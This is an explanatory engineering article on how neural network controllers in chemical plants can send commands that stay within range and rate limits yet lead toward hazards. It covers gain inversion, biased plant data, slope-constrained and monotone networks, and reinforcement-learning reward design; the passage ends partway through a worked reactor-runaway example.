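# Plausible but wrong outputs from neural process controllers

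## Neural process controllers and what counts as a plausible but wrong command

A neural process controller is a trained neural network whose output sets, or helps to set, a valve position or setpoint in an operating plant. A setpoint is the target value that a lower-level controller tries to hold. Chemical works, power stations and water-treatment plants already use many automatic controllers, most of them far simpler, and a neural network usually works alongside these rather than replacing them. One way a neural controller can fail is by sending a plausible but wrong command. Such a command stays within its permitted range and rate of change but, in the plant's present state, leads toward a hazard such as an overflow, a runaway reaction or a toxic release.

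### The control loop and the layers around it

The basic unit of automatic control is the loop. A sensor measures something, such as the level in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with the setpoint and computes a command. A valve moves to the commanded position, which changes the flow and then the level, and the sensor measures the level again. Most industrial controllers use a formula called PID (proportional-integral-derivative), which computes the command from the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. An engineer can predict roughly how a PID controller will behave from its three tuning constants, but nobody can do that from the thousands of weights in a neural network.

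Engineers also restrict the commands a controller may send. A clamp sets any command beyond a fixed upper or lower bound to that bound, and a rate limit caps how fast the command may change.

Plants have several layers of protection, and the basic control loop is the innermost. The next layer is alarms, which alert an operator when a measurement crosses a limit, ideally early enough for the operator to diagnose the problem and act. If that fails, a safety instrumented system with its own sensors, logic and valves shuts the process down when a measurement reaches a trip limit. The last layer consists of relief devices (spring-loaded valves and bursting discs), which open under pressure without electronics and vent the contents somewhere less dangerous.

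These outer layers respond to the state of the plant and generally don't check the command itself, so a bad command has to move the plant partway toward a hazardous state before any layer reacts. Each layer's response is more disruptive than the last. An alarm takes some attention, a trip can stop production for days, and a relief valve may itself release material. The layers also cover only the hazards that the designers foresaw and installed sensors to detect.

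### Four places for a network

A network can replace the controller and command the valve directly, so its mistakes affect the process immediately. For example, a network that closes a cooling-water valve by a few percent each minute, always within the rate limit, removes cooling that a heat-releasing reaction may need ten minutes later.

A more cautious arrangement is for the network to choose setpoints while PID loops control the valves. This protects the plant from jerky valve movements but not from a wrong setpoint. If the network sets the reactor temperature ten degrees too high, the PID loop will accurately hold the reactor at that temperature. The measurement then matches the setpoint, so there is no gap between the two to signal trouble, as there usually is when a loop has a problem.

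The network can also serve as the model inside a predictive controller. At each step, the controller uses the model to forecast how the plant would respond to different sequences of future moves. It picks the best-scoring sequence whose forecast stays within limits, sends the first move, and repeats the process at the next step. The network only supplies forecasts, but these determine which commands look safe. If it underestimates the pressure rise that follows extra feed, the controller will keep adding feed after the real plant has passed its pressure limit, because the forecast still shows every limit being met. Optimisation makes this worse, because the search for the best-scoring sequence tends to find sequences for which the forecast is too favourable.

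Finally, a network can act as a soft sensor, a model that uses temperatures, pressures and flows to estimate a quantity nobody measures directly, such as the impurity in a distillation product. A loop then controls the estimate. If the network underestimates the impurity, a conventional controller that is working correctly will cut back the steam and let more impurity through. Operators may not catch the mistake, because their screens, and perhaps an alarm, may use the same estimate.

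### A formal definition

Let $x_k$ be the state of the plant at step $k$: its levels, temperatures, pressures, compositions and present valve positions. The controller sends a command $u_k$, and the plant moves to $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, d_k)$, where $d_k$ stands for disturbances such as a change in feed quality. The usual limits on the command are

$$u_{\min} \le u_k \le u_{\max}, \qquad |u_k - u_{k-1}| \le r.$$

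A state is recoverable if some sequence of commands, all within these limits, keeps the plant out of danger from then on. $R$ is the set of recoverable states. A command is plausible but wrong when it satisfies both limits, $x_k$ belongs to $R$, and $x_{k+1}$ does not.

The requirement that $x_k$ belongs to $R$ matters, because it means that a better permitted command existed. (Strictly, this holds for disturbances that the controller could have allowed for. If a sudden disturbance would have pushed the plant out of $R$ whatever the controller sent, the command is not to blame.)

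A made-up tank shows how this works with numbers. It overflows at 50 m³, and 10 m³/h flows out of it whatever happens. The network commands the inflow, anywhere from 0 to 20 m³/h, and may change it by at most 0.2 m³/h per minute. Suppose the inflow stands at 20. Bringing it down to 10, where the level stops rising, takes 50 minutes at the fastest permitted rate. Over those 50 minutes the surplus averages 5 m³/h, so the tank gains about 4.2 m³. With the inflow at 20, then, the tank is recoverable only while it holds less than about 45.8 m³. For a surplus $q$, a volume $V$ and a rate limit $r$, the general condition is

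$$V + \frac{q^2}{2r} \le V_{\max}.$$

When the tank holds 45.5 m³, the network can still prevent an overflow by starting to cut the inflow immediately. If it holds the inflow at 20 for five more minutes, the tank reaches 46.3 m³, and no permitted sequence of commands can prevent the overflow. The inflow is in range throughout, its rate of change is zero, and the tank still has more than 7% of its volume free.

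No list of forbidden values can catch this failure, because the same command of 20 m³/h would have been fine with the tank half empty. The rate limit, though protective, also made the tank unrecoverable sooner. With a limit ten times looser, the inflow could have come down in five minutes and the threshold would have been about 49.6 m³.

An accident can still be prevented after the process leaves $R$, because the definition counts only the commands available to the controller. A safety instrumented system can shut a separate inlet valve regardless of the controller's rate limit. From 46.3 m³ onward, basic control can no longer prevent an accident, so the outer layers have to.

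The strict definition picks out only the command that crosses the boundary of $R$, even though the hour of generous inflow beforehand used up the margin and was surely part of the cause. The looser wording, that a command "leads toward a hazard", covers this case but is less exact. Safety engineers have long considered a similar boundary. Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York, noted that analysts often identify a hazard as the last state from which a system can still go either to safety or to an unsafe state. Here, that is a state at the boundary of $R$.

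Some related faults are easier to deal with. An out-of-range output breaks the first limit, and the clamp cuts it back to the bound, although the bound may itself be a bad command in the present state, in which case the clamp turns an obvious error into a plausible one. A frozen output no longer responds to the network's inputs, but this may not be clear from the output alone. The network that held 20 m³/h for five minutes might have frozen, or it might have computed 20 afresh every second. A watchdog timer, which checks for a regular signal from a program, would catch a program that had stopped but not one that was running and producing wrong outputs. A merely inefficient command wastes steam or product while the plant stays in $R$, so the harm is economic. It can be hard to separate inefficient commands from unsafe ones, though, because running closer to a limit often saves energy while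 reducing the safety margin.

### Believable errors in safety analysis

The network's hardware in the tank example works, and the network computes exactly what its training produced, so an engineer who counts only breakdowns would record no failure. Pumfrey argues for defining failure more broadly, as a departure from intended behaviour, because a reliable system with a faulty specification or design may be "reliably performing unsafe actions". He acknowledges that this is contentious and that many American practitioners measure failure against the specification instead. The choice of definition makes a large difference for a network, since engineers can rarely write down the right command for every state of a plant.

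Pumfrey also describes failures that are inherently undetectable, at least from inside the system. In important cases, a component has failed but "continues to produce believable information". His simplest example is a broken call button for a lift. The lift controller cannot detect that someone is pressing it, because the absence of a signal is normal. He adds two cases closer to process control: sensors that drift, and controllers whose internal model gradually stops matching reality. These correspond well to a soft sensor and a predictive controller, although he was writing about conventional computer systems.

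The first version of his own method, SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), called this sort of error "subtle". SHARD adapts the process industry's HAZOP, or hazard and operability study, to flows of information in a computer system. In a HAZOP, a team works through a plant drawing and uses guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to think up departures from the design. SHARD's first version borrowed a classification from the researchers Bondavalli and Simoncini and divided wrong values into coarse errors, which the recipient can detect, and subtle errors, which the recipient cannot. For a number that a program reads from an input device, Pumfrey's table described coarse errors as "out of range" and subtle errors as "incorrect in range". For a number that a program writes to an output device, such as a valve command, the table had no coarse entry, so any wrong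 value counted as subtle.

SHARD dropped the division after trials. A team studying an avionics subsystem found it hard to apply, because it was not always clear whether "undetectable" meant that nobody could ever devise a detector or only that the current design lacked one. A later study of a computer-assisted braking system showed that missing and mistimed messages can also be detectable or undetectable. The final version of SHARD has five guide words (omission, commission, early, late and value) and treats detection as a separate step. The analyst first considers whether anything could ever detect the deviation, and then whether the mechanisms in the design are good enough.

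This revision seems right for process controllers too. Whether a wrong command is subtle depends on what information a check can compare it with. A check that has only the permitted range cannot detect that 20 m³/h is wrong for a nearly full tank, but simple arithmetic would reveal the error if the check also had the level, the outflow and the tank's volume. However, the revision removed a useful prompt. An analyst given only the word "value" might write "inflow too high", list the clamp as protection and move on. The thesis offers no evidence on how often that happens, and none of its main case studies, which came from aircraft, warships and a car braking system, involved neural networks.

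*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) extends HAZOP to systems with machine-learning components. Its method, HILLS, examines the whole system, then the life cycle of the learned model (including data collection, labelling and deployment), then the model's internal layers. It adds the guide words wrong, invalid, incomplete, perturbed and incapable. None of these specifically describes a command that is in range but hazardous in the present state. "Wrong" means a wrong setting or data value, whether or not the value looks credible. "Invalid" comes closer, because its definition includes data that may conflict with other components, but it doesn't cover what a command will do to the physical system. The paper recommends a consistency check against badly cleaned training data, but its example is a range check, which a plausible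 but wrong command passes by definition.

The choice of case study may explain part of this. The case study is an autonomous underwater vehicle that has to find and enter a dock, and the published analysis concentrates on perception, the network that locates objects in camera images. For reasons of space, it leaves out the learned motion planning, where command errors would have come up. Qi and colleagues also discuss STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), a technique that focuses on unsafe control actions, and they intend to explore it for learning-enabled systems. The term "unsafe control action" describes a plausible but wrong command better than anything in either set of guide words.

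### What plants let learned models set

Recent deployments differ a good deal in how much authority they give the model. Almost all the evidence about them comes from the companies that built or sell the systems.

The chemical company Evonik reported in its own magazine in November 2026 that its COMPAS system is in use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. COMPAS recommends efficient operating points on a dashboard, and Evonik says the human operator makes the final decision. In effect, the model chooses setpoints and the operator can reject them, so the arrangement depends on the operator's ability to recognise a bad recommendation that looks like a good one.

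Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a press release from the Japanese maker of control systems, describes a more direct form of authority. It announced that version R7.02 of CENTUM, the company's plant control system, would support "AI control" and include "AI estimation", with sales starting on 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written French news summary and so a weaker source, adds that the control function computes commands inside the station that runs the ordinary loops. Operators follow it from their usual screens as they would a PID loop, which suggests that they supervise it rather than approve each move. The estimation function is a soft sensor. In a 35-day trial in 2022, the same control technique controlled two valves on a distillation column, and the plant formally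 adopted it in 2023. Its learning algorithm, FKDPP, uses kernel functions rather than a neural network, so it is closely related to a neural process controller but not strictly one. Letting it control a valve still raises the same question about plausible errors.

Honeywell, another control system vendor, makes stronger claims. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) carries the company's June announcement of a live proof of concept at Borouge International's Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi. Honeywell says the platform makes "recommendations and automated decisions" and acts on the operator's behalf to help resolve abnormal situations. At least some actions therefore seem to go ahead without a person's approval, but the description doesn't specify which valves or setpoints they can affect.

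## How a trained network comes to give the wrong command

A learned model that sets a valve or a setpoint needs a roughly correct process gain, which is how much, and in which direction, a process variable finally moves per unit change in a command. If opening a cooling valve by one percentage point finally lowers a reactor's temperature by 0.5 °C, the gain is −0.5 °C per point. A controller that works from a model roughly divides the change it needs by this gain. When the reactor is 2 °C too hot, it divides −2 by −0.5 and opens the valve by 4 points. If the model's gain is +0.5 instead, the same division gives −4, so the controller closes the valve by 4 points and the reactor gets hotter. Engineers call this sign error gain inversion, and a network can have it while predicting its training data almost perfectly.

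### A close fit with the wrong slope

Suppose a made-up plant produces two grades of a product, one with the cooling valve about 40% open and the other with it about 60% open. The true steady temperature is $T = 100 - 0.5u$, where $u$ is the valve opening in percent, so the two grades run at 80 °C and 70 °C. The plant crosses the range in between quickly, and its usable records all lie within one point of 40% or 60%. Training on those records could produce this very small network, with two hidden units:

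$$\hat T = 75 + 6\tanh(3x) - 14.4\tanh(x), \qquad x = \frac{u-50}{10}.$$

Where there are data, the network's error is below 0.15 °C, and its slope at 40% and 60% valve opening is −0.59, fairly close to the true −0.5. A test on held-back records would also give excellent results, because those records come from around the same two valve openings. Even in the gap between the grades, the predicted temperature is never more than about 1.6 °C off. But between about 48.3% and 51.7%, the predicted temperature rises as the valve opens, with a slope of +0.36 at 50%.

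Suppose a controller uses this network. At each step, it takes the model's slope at the present valve position, computes the move that should remove the temperature error, and moves the valve by at most half a percentage point. Hot feed arrives, and the valve needs to go from 40% to 55%. The controller correctly opens it as far as 48%, but just past that point the slope turns positive and the controller closes the valve again. Just below 48% the slope is negative, so the controller reopens it. The valve hovers near 48% however hot the reactor becomes, even though every command is in range and every move is within the rate limit. The rate limit contributes to the problem, since one larger move could have carried the valve past the region where the slope has the wrong sign.

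This can happen because a small error in the height of a curve puts no limit on the error in its slope. Adding a ripple $\varepsilon\sin(\omega u)$ to a correct curve changes the predictions by at most $\varepsilon$ but the slope by up to $\varepsilon\omega$. A ripple of 0.1 °C that repeats every half point of valve opening changes the slope by up to 1.26 °C per point. That is enough to reverse the sign of a gain of −0.5 at many valve positions, and ordinary sensor noise would hide the ripple.

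Turner, Guiver and colleagues (2004), in *Computer method and apparatus for constraining a non-linear approximator*, a patent held by the control software company AspenTech, make the same point about ordinary training. The algorithms focus on the model's error and do little or nothing to control its derivative, so the network's output could follow almost any path between two regions with plenty of data.

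Networks that compute the command directly, without an explicit model, have a similar problem. In *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control With Guaranteed Local Stability*, Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2022) trained networks to imitate an optimal controller for a simulated unmanned aircraft. A surprisingly large fraction of the networks failed to stabilise the aircraft, even though they approximated the controller accurately. One followed the optimal path closely, then suddenly diverged and settled at the wrong steady state. Some reactors also run at operating points that are unstable without control, and accuracy on test data seems no better at predicting whether a network will stabilise them.

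### Flat regions and gains that become proportional

In the cooling example, the slope passes through zero at the edges of the inverted stretch. This causes a separate problem, because dividing by a gain near zero gives a very large move. With a model gain of −0.01, the calculated correction for a 2 °C error is 200 points of valve opening, twice the valve's full travel.

Conventional networks also level off far from their training data. Many use hidden units with S-shaped functions such as tanh, whose slope is steepest in the middle and approaches zero on both sides. Sayyar-Rodsari, Hartman and Schweiger (2020), in *Empirical Modeling with Globally Enforced General Constraints*, a patent application from Rockwell Automation, demonstrate this on the curve $y = 0.01x^2$. They trained a network on $x$ from −10 to 10 and got a very precise fit. When they tested it from −100 to 100, the true curve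 rose to 100, but the network's output levelled off and its gain fell to zero, while the true gain at $x = 100$ is 2. The test used a parabola rather than a plant, but the flattening comes from the hidden units, so it should also occur when a plant drifts outside the range of the training data. Stanley (1993), in *Neural Networks for Fault Diagnosis Based on Model Errors or Data Reconciliation*, warned that such networks can give meaningless results outside their data without any sign of it, and abandoned them for a type that can flag unfamiliar inputs.

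With several valves and several measurements, every gain can have the right sign and a reasonable size and the controller can still compute absurd moves. Suppose two valves heat two zones of a vessel. In the model, each valve warms its own zone by 1.00 °C per point and the other zone by 0.98 °C. The operator wants the first zone 1 °C warmer and the second 1 °C cooler. The controller can achieve this only through the small difference between the two valves' effects, so it computes

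$$\Delta u = \frac{1}{1 - 0.98} = 50$$

points of opening on one valve and 50 points of closing on the other. If the true cross-effect is 0.60, then 2.5 points each way would have been enough, and the 50-point moves would heat one zone by 20 °C and cool the other by 20 °C. With 1.02 in the model instead of 0.98, the controller would make moves of the same size in the opposite directions. A limit that accepts any gain from 0.5 to 1.5 accepts all of these models, because the fault lies in how the gains relate to one another. (Some real processes do have nearly proportional gains. For these the large moves are correct in principle, though very sensitive to error.)

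### Records of the old controller

Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help, because most plant data are recorded while a controller is already running. *Method and apparatus for training a system model with gain constraints* (Hartman, Piche and Gerules, 2006), a patent from Pavilion Technologies, gives a simple example. Base flows into a stirred tank at a constant rate, and a controller adjusts the flow of acid to hold the pH (which falls as acidity rises) steady. Whenever the pH goes up, the controller adds more acid. The records therefore show high acid flow together with high pH, and a network trained on them learns that acid raises pH. Once the network controls the tank, it responds to a high pH by cutting the acid, and the pH climbs further.

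The algebra shows how completely the cause can disappear from the data. Let $y$ be the deviation in pH and $a$ the deviation in acid flow. The real tank obeys $y = -ga + d$, where $g$ is the true strength of the acid and $d$ is a disturbance. If the old controller simply set $a = Ky$, then every record satisfies

$$y = \frac{a}{K},$$

whatever the value of $g$. The network fits a slope of $+1/K$, which describes the old controller and contains nothing about the tank. Real records are messier, since delays and integral action leave some trace of $g$, but it may be too faint to fix the sign.

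If operators open the cooling valve whenever a reactor runs hot, the records will link more cooling with higher temperature. A network trained on those records will predict well while the operators stay in charge. A trial in which it only makes forecasts could therefore go smoothly, even though the relation will break when the network takes over the valve.

Operators who always change two flows together cause a different problem. Suppose the true temperature change is $2f - c$, where $f$ is the change in feed and $c$ the change in coolant, and the operators always keep $f = c$. The formula $-f + 2c$ then fits every record equally well, although both its signs are wrong. As Hartman and colleagues point out, correlated inputs leave the individual gains undetermined, so an engineer who supplies the correct signs loses no accuracy. In the pH case, by contrast, imposing the correct sign worsens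 the fit to the historical records, so an engineer who chose between those two pH models by prediction error would pick the dangerous one.

### The case against neural networks in control

*The State Space Bounded Derivative Network* (Turner and Guiver, 2003) gives ten reasons for never using neural networks in a control scheme that directly affects a process plant. They include zero gain, gain inversion, correlated gains and extrapolation. A predictive controller makes assumptions about future disturbances at every step, so it has to forecast through combinations of valve positions and disturbances that the plant has seldom or never operated under. The paper also plots the derivative of a cross-validated network trained on real industrial data. Turner and Guiver argue that the peaks and troughs in this plot reflect where the data lie and reveal little about how the process behaves.

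Their other reasons are practical. They say that every neural network used in industrial control has had to be restrained, for example by hard limits on its gains or by a second model that takes over outside the range of the training data. They compare such a network to a control valve that sticks at random and occasionally reverses, which they say nobody would install even with ordinary valves around it to protect the plant. They add that networks need expensive plant tests to produce training data and must be retrained repeatedly as the process changes.

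Both authors worked for AspenTech, and the paper presents a competing product, Aspen Apollo. Their example of suppression is an earlier patent in the same family as Hartman and colleagues', so this was partly a dispute between vendors. But the mathematics doesn't depend on who employed them, and their rivals came to accept it. Hartman is a co-inventor on the Rockwell application, in which Sayyar-Rodsari and colleagues describe zero gains and valves that open when they should close in nearly the same terms.

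The paper is much weaker on how often this happens. It gives no count of commercial neural controllers that moved a valve the wrong way, and no comparison of accident or trip rates. Its evidence for Apollo is a 93% fit to polypropylene data, simulated grade changes, a claim of more than 30 polymer applications, and a testimonial from the IT manager of a customer, SABIC Europe. The ten reasons show that an unconstrained network can have these faults, but not that engineers of the time failed to catch them.

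Turner (2007), in *Automated product grade transitions, exposing the inherent and latent dangers*, extended the objection to networks that move valves indirectly. Turner was mainly concerned with changes of product grade, which Turner considers the most safety-critical procedures in manufacturing apart from start-up and shutdown. A grade change is risky for a network because, as in the cooling example, it takes the plant through the range with the fewest records. The objection also seems reasonable for soft sensors, because a conventional loop that acts on an estimate with an inverted slope will move its valve the wrong way.

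### Constraining the slope

One remedy was already in print when Turner and Guiver wrote, and they criticised it. Hartman (2000), in *Training Feedforward Neural Networks with Gain Constraints*, made the slope part of what the training tries to get right. In the later patent, the quantity to minimise has a data term and a penalty term. For one output and one input it is, in simplified form,

$$E = \sum_p (t_p - y_p)^2 + \lambda \sum_p f\!\left(\frac{\partial y_p}{\partial x_p}\right),$$

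where $t_p$ is the measured output for training example $p$, $y_p$ is the network's prediction, and $f$ is zero while the slope lies between two bounds and grows as it moves outside them. The engineer supplies the bounds. For the pH tank, the upper bound on the gain from acid to pH would be zero or slightly less.

Turner and Guiver objected that this checks the gain at only a tiny sample of possible inputs. Extrapolation training, described in Hartman and colleagues' patent, partly addresses this objection. The program generates random inputs across the whole permitted range, including places with no data, and applies only the slope penalty to them. This probably removes most large inverted regions, but it can't cover everything, because ten inputs divided into ten intervals each have ten billion combinations.

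The method also deliberately lets some training examples, typically 10–20%, break a gain constraint "to any degree" before it counts the constraint as violated, because forcing every outlier to comply can badly distort the model. This is reasonable for a model that has to be good on average, but a network controlling a valve can finish training successfully with an inverted slope at up to a fifth of the examples. Gain-constrained training therefore makes wrong slopes rarer but does not guarantee the slope at any particular input.

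Turner and Guiver's alternative does give a guarantee. The bounded-derivative network is the integral of an ordinary tanh network, so its own derivative is a tanh network, and tanh always lies between −1 and 1. In a simplified version with one input,

$$y = b + \alpha x + \sum_j \beta_j \log\cosh(\gamma_j x + \delta_j),$$

$$\frac{dy}{dx} = \alpha + \sum_j \beta_j\gamma_j \tanh(\gamma_j x + \delta_j).$$

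The slope always lies between $\alpha - \sum_j|\beta_j\gamma_j|$ and $\alpha + \sum_j|\beta_j\gamma_j|$. If training keeps $\alpha$ larger than the sum, the slope is positive for every input, and no inputs need to be sampled. Turner and Guiver plot the function $\log\cosh(x) + 1.1x$, whose slope runs from 0.1 to 2.1, so it never reverses or goes flat. Far from the data, it continues as a straight line. Hartman's side later adopted a similar idea. Sayyar-Rodsari and colleagues use hidden units whose slope always lies between 0 and 1, which gives gain bounds that hold for all inputs, though they note that the actual gains may lie well inside these bounds.

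These bounds apply to the model, and the plant may behave differently. A model gain of 0.2 satisfies bounds of 0.1 and 2.1 even if the plant's true gain is 2, and the controller would then make moves ten times too large. Turner and Guiver also claim guaranteed invertibility, but their published equations bound each gain separately. In the example with two heating valves, bounds of 0.5 and 1.5 on every gain would still permit the nearly proportional gains that led to 50-point moves.

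The guarantee also depends on the engineer's choice of sign. Turner and Guiver, in *Introducing the bounded derivative network*, acknowledge that extrapolation is typically an advantage only when the process is completely understood. Some gains change sign. For example, more air makes a burner hotter when it is short of air but cooler when it already has too much. Hartman and colleagues report that a single change of sign is enough to model the overwhelming majority of industrial processes, and they offer a simplified model that allows exactly one. If an engineer imposes a constant sign on a process whose gain changes sign, the model will have an inverted gain over part of the range, and the architecture will prevent training from correcting it. For the same reason, the 2003 paper can't be right to call the constrained network a universal approximator, one that can copy any continuous function,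 and Turner and colleagues state in their patent that it is not one.

### Monotone networks

A monotone network provides a simpler guarantee, that its output never falls when a chosen input rises. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) obtains this by keeping all the weights non-negative, for example by resetting any negative weight to zero after each training step. When an input rises, each unit's output then rises or stays the same, and so does the output of the whole network.

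*Monotonic Neural Network* (2021), which models chiller plants to save energy, reports that making a network monotone by requiring non-negative weights reduces its ability to fit the data, and adds direct connections from the inputs to the hidden layers to recover some of that ability. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025), a review, describes later networks that are always monotone because they are built as the gradient of a convex function. It cites uses in power-grid frequency and voltage control where the controller's monotone form guarantees stability. This is a stronger guarantee than a correct sign, but it relies on properties of the grid that a reactor may not share. The review also finds monotone networks harder to train than standard ones.

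Monotone networks rule out inversion but generally not zero gain. *Physics-Constrained Taylor Neural Networks for Learning and Control of Dynamical Systems* (2024) keeps the relevant slopes non-negative with a ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a flat stretch still satisfies the condition. A controller that divides by such a slope can compute a huge move in the right direction. The bounded-derivative network is safer in this respect if the engineer sets its lower bound above zero.

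Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues use networks that compute commands directly. The architecture forces the command's slope to equal that of a standard linear optimal controller at one point, the target state. The system then returns to the target from any state close enough to it, even if the network is poorly trained. This guarantee does not extend to states further away, and it assumes that the equations behind the linear controller are correct.

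### Wrong inputs and incomplete rewards

A network that responds correctly to changes in its inputs can still give a wrong command when an input is believable but wrong. If a level sensor reads a little low, for example, the network sends a command that would suit a slightly emptier tank. Gaps in the training data and exploratory actions during learning also cause wrong commands.

The objective can also be wrong. Reinforcement learning trains a network without examples of correct commands. The training program tries commands, usually on a simulated plant, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts the network to increase the total reward. A hazard that doesn't lower the reward has no effect on what the network learns.

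*Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a concrete reward for a simulated stirred reactor:

$$r = -\left[u^2 + 10^6\,(C_A - C_{A,\mathrm{ref}})^2\right]\cdot\frac{e^{5t/t_{\mathrm{end}}}-1}{e^5-1}.$$

Here $u$ is the valve opening, from 0 to 1, $C_A$ is the concentration of the reactant, and $C_{A,\mathrm{ref}}$ is its target. The network receives the temperatures of the reactor and its cooling jacket as inputs, but the reward has no term for a temperature limit. Two commands that lead to the same concentration with the same valve opening score equally, even if one of them passes through a dangerous temperature on the way. The last factor grows over the run to emphasise the final steady state, and halfway through it is only 7.6% of its final value. A brief temperature excursion early in a run would therefore lower the reward very little,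 even if it disturbed the concentration. This may be harmless in the reactor studied, but on a plant where the danger lies in the transient, the same formula would give most weight to the wrong part of the run.

Adding a penalty for the hazard to the reward helps, but it usually discourages the hazard without ruling it out. *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control* (2025) sets limits on the states and commands of a simulated reactor and penalizes violations in the reward. It notes that even the optimal policy may then violate the limits slightly. If the penalty is too small compared with the gain in production, the violations will be larger.

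A more formal approach maximises performance while keeping the expected total of violations within a limit. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) illustrates this with a maximum temperature and stresses that the guarantee is only statistical. Suppose each unsafe step counts as one violation and the limit is an average of 0.1 per run. A controller that spends ten steps above the maximum temperature in one run out of every hundred averages exactly 0.1, so it stays within the limit even though the one bad run might destroy the reactor.

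### Measured violations in simulated plants

Two simulation studies from 2025 counted how often learned controllers took a plant past its limits when nothing checked their commands. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) simulated a reactor that makes a polymer in batches. In their direct version, the network sets the feed rate and the inlet water temperatures of the cooling jacket and an external heat exchanger. The process has several hard limits, including one on the temperature the contents would reach without cooling, and breaking any of them incurs a high penalty.

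Brandner and Lucia trained 288 direct controllers, using three reward designs and 96 combinations of training settings for each, and ran them on 50 batches with new starting conditions. Only 58 controllers converted 99% of the raw material within five hours in every batch. Of these, only two broke constraints in fewer than 5% of the states visited. The best one did so in 1.54% of states, an average of 6.3 violations per batch. Brandner and Lucia selected this controller for having the fewest violations, so its result makes direct learning look better than it is. However, the problem is hard, and one of the two conventional methods in the comparison also broke constraints, in 0.03% of states.

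Braniff and Tian (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, based their simulation on a real process incident. Above 480 K, a second reaction releases heat fast enough to run away. The target temperature was only 5 K below that limit, and the controller could change only the rate of heat removal. They trained a standard algorithm, DDPG, twice from different random starting points, for 50 episodes each. An episode ended with a penalty of 100,000 if the temperature passed 480 K. The run with a good starting point broke the limit in one episode (2%), and the run with a poor one in nine (18%). Neither seems to have broken it in ten test episodes after training, judging by the test costs, none of which includes the penalty. The violations therefore show the danger of learning on a real plant more than that of using the finished controller.

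Both studies count how often the plant's state went beyond a limit. The algorithms normally confine each command to a fixed range, so the commands that led to these violations were almost certainly in range. Some may still have changed too abruptly to pass a plant's rate limit, since Brandner and Lucia penalised large steps without forbidding them. A broken limit in a simulation also doesn't always mean that the plant was past recovery. The studies are good evidence that in-range commands from a learned controller can take a plant outside its limits, even when the reward penalises this heavily. But they are poor evidence of how often this happens in real plants, where engineers would discard most of those 288 controllers before putting them into use.

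### Giving the network less to decide

Brandner and Lucia's main proposal is for the network to set the parameters of an operating recipe, the fixed sequence of phases that operators already use for a batch. Their recipe has three phases and 14 parameters, including how fast to ramp up the feed, which temperature to hold, how strongly the temperature controller reacts, and when to move to the next phase. Before each phase, the network sets the parameters to suit the reactor's current state. Ordinary PI controllers (PID without the derivative term) then regulate the temperature.

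With the same training settings and the same 50 test batches, the best recipe controller for each of the three reward designs broke no constraints. On average, their batches finished more than an hour sooner than those run with a manually tuned recipe. This is a large improvement on direct control, plausibly because the network makes far fewer decisions and even an untrained one starts from a sensible procedure.

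Zero violations in 50 batches does not prove that the controller is safe. The result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% of batches, and testing used the same simulator as training. Brandner and Lucia argue that the recipe should be safe within a range of parameters that experts have certified, so safety depends heavily on those experts' judgment. Mistakes also last longer, because a temperature setpoint that is wrong for the present batch but inside the certified range stays in force for a whole phase.

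Braniff and Tian leave the network in direct control but give it a safer starting point. They build a network that exactly reproduces a linear predictive controller, including its temperature limit, and add extra layers whose output is zero at first. Training then changes the controller in small steps. The reactor never exceeded 480 K in the 50 training episodes, and the controller's average test cost was 92, compared with 664 and 604 for the two ordinary runs. The starting controller's guarantees hold for a linear approximation of the reactor, and training is not formally guaranteed to preserve them. Braniff and Tian express "heuristic confidence" that training will improve performance, but performance got slightly worse in four of the ten tests.

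In the 2026 self-optimising design, the network no longer sends the command, but it still determines where the valve ends up. The network learns a function $f(y)$ of the measurements $y$, and a PI controller holds the difference $c = u - f(y)$ at zero, which makes $u$ equal to $f(y)$. Control was smoother than with the baseline method.

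## Why alarms, clamps and rate limits let these commands through

Clamps, rate limits and most alarms each compare one number with a fixed limit. A harmful command can stay within all of these limits until it is too late to correct, as the hypothetical reactor below shows. All figures for this reactor come from its equations, not from a real plant.

### A permitted command that starts a runaway

A liquid reacts in a stirred vessel and gives off heat. A jacket around the vessel carries coolant, and a neural network commands the jacket temperature $T_c$. The set-up simplifies a common test problem in process control. *Temperature regulation of a nonlinear CSTR using a global-guided optimization-based PID framework*, for example, also controls a reactor through its jacket temperature. With temperatures in kelvin, time in seconds and heat flows in kilowatts, the reactor temperature $T$ obeys

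$$20{,}000\,\frac{dT}{dt} = 200\,e^{(T-350)/10} - 25\,(T-T_c).$$

The 20,000 is the heat capacity in kJ/K, the exponential term is the heat the reaction releases, and the last term is the heat the jacket removes. The network may set $T_c$ anywhere from 330 to 350 K and change it by up to 0.5 K per minute. A high-temperature alarm sounds at 360 K, and the vessel becomes dangerous at 380 K. In normal operation the reactor is at 350 K and the jacket is at 342 K, so the jacket removes the 200 kW that the reaction releases.

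As the reactor gets hotter, heat removal rises linearly but heat release rises exponentially. According to the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, this mismatch is why reactions can run away. With the jacket at 342 K, release and removal are equal at two reactor temperatures, 350 K and about 354.3 K. If a disturbance warms the reactor to 353 K, removal exceeds release and the temperature falls back to 350 K, but if the reactor reaches 355 K, release exceeds removal and the temperature keeps climbing. Pharmaceutical Online (1999) explains the same two temperatures with a Semenov plot, a graph of heat release and heat removal against temperature.

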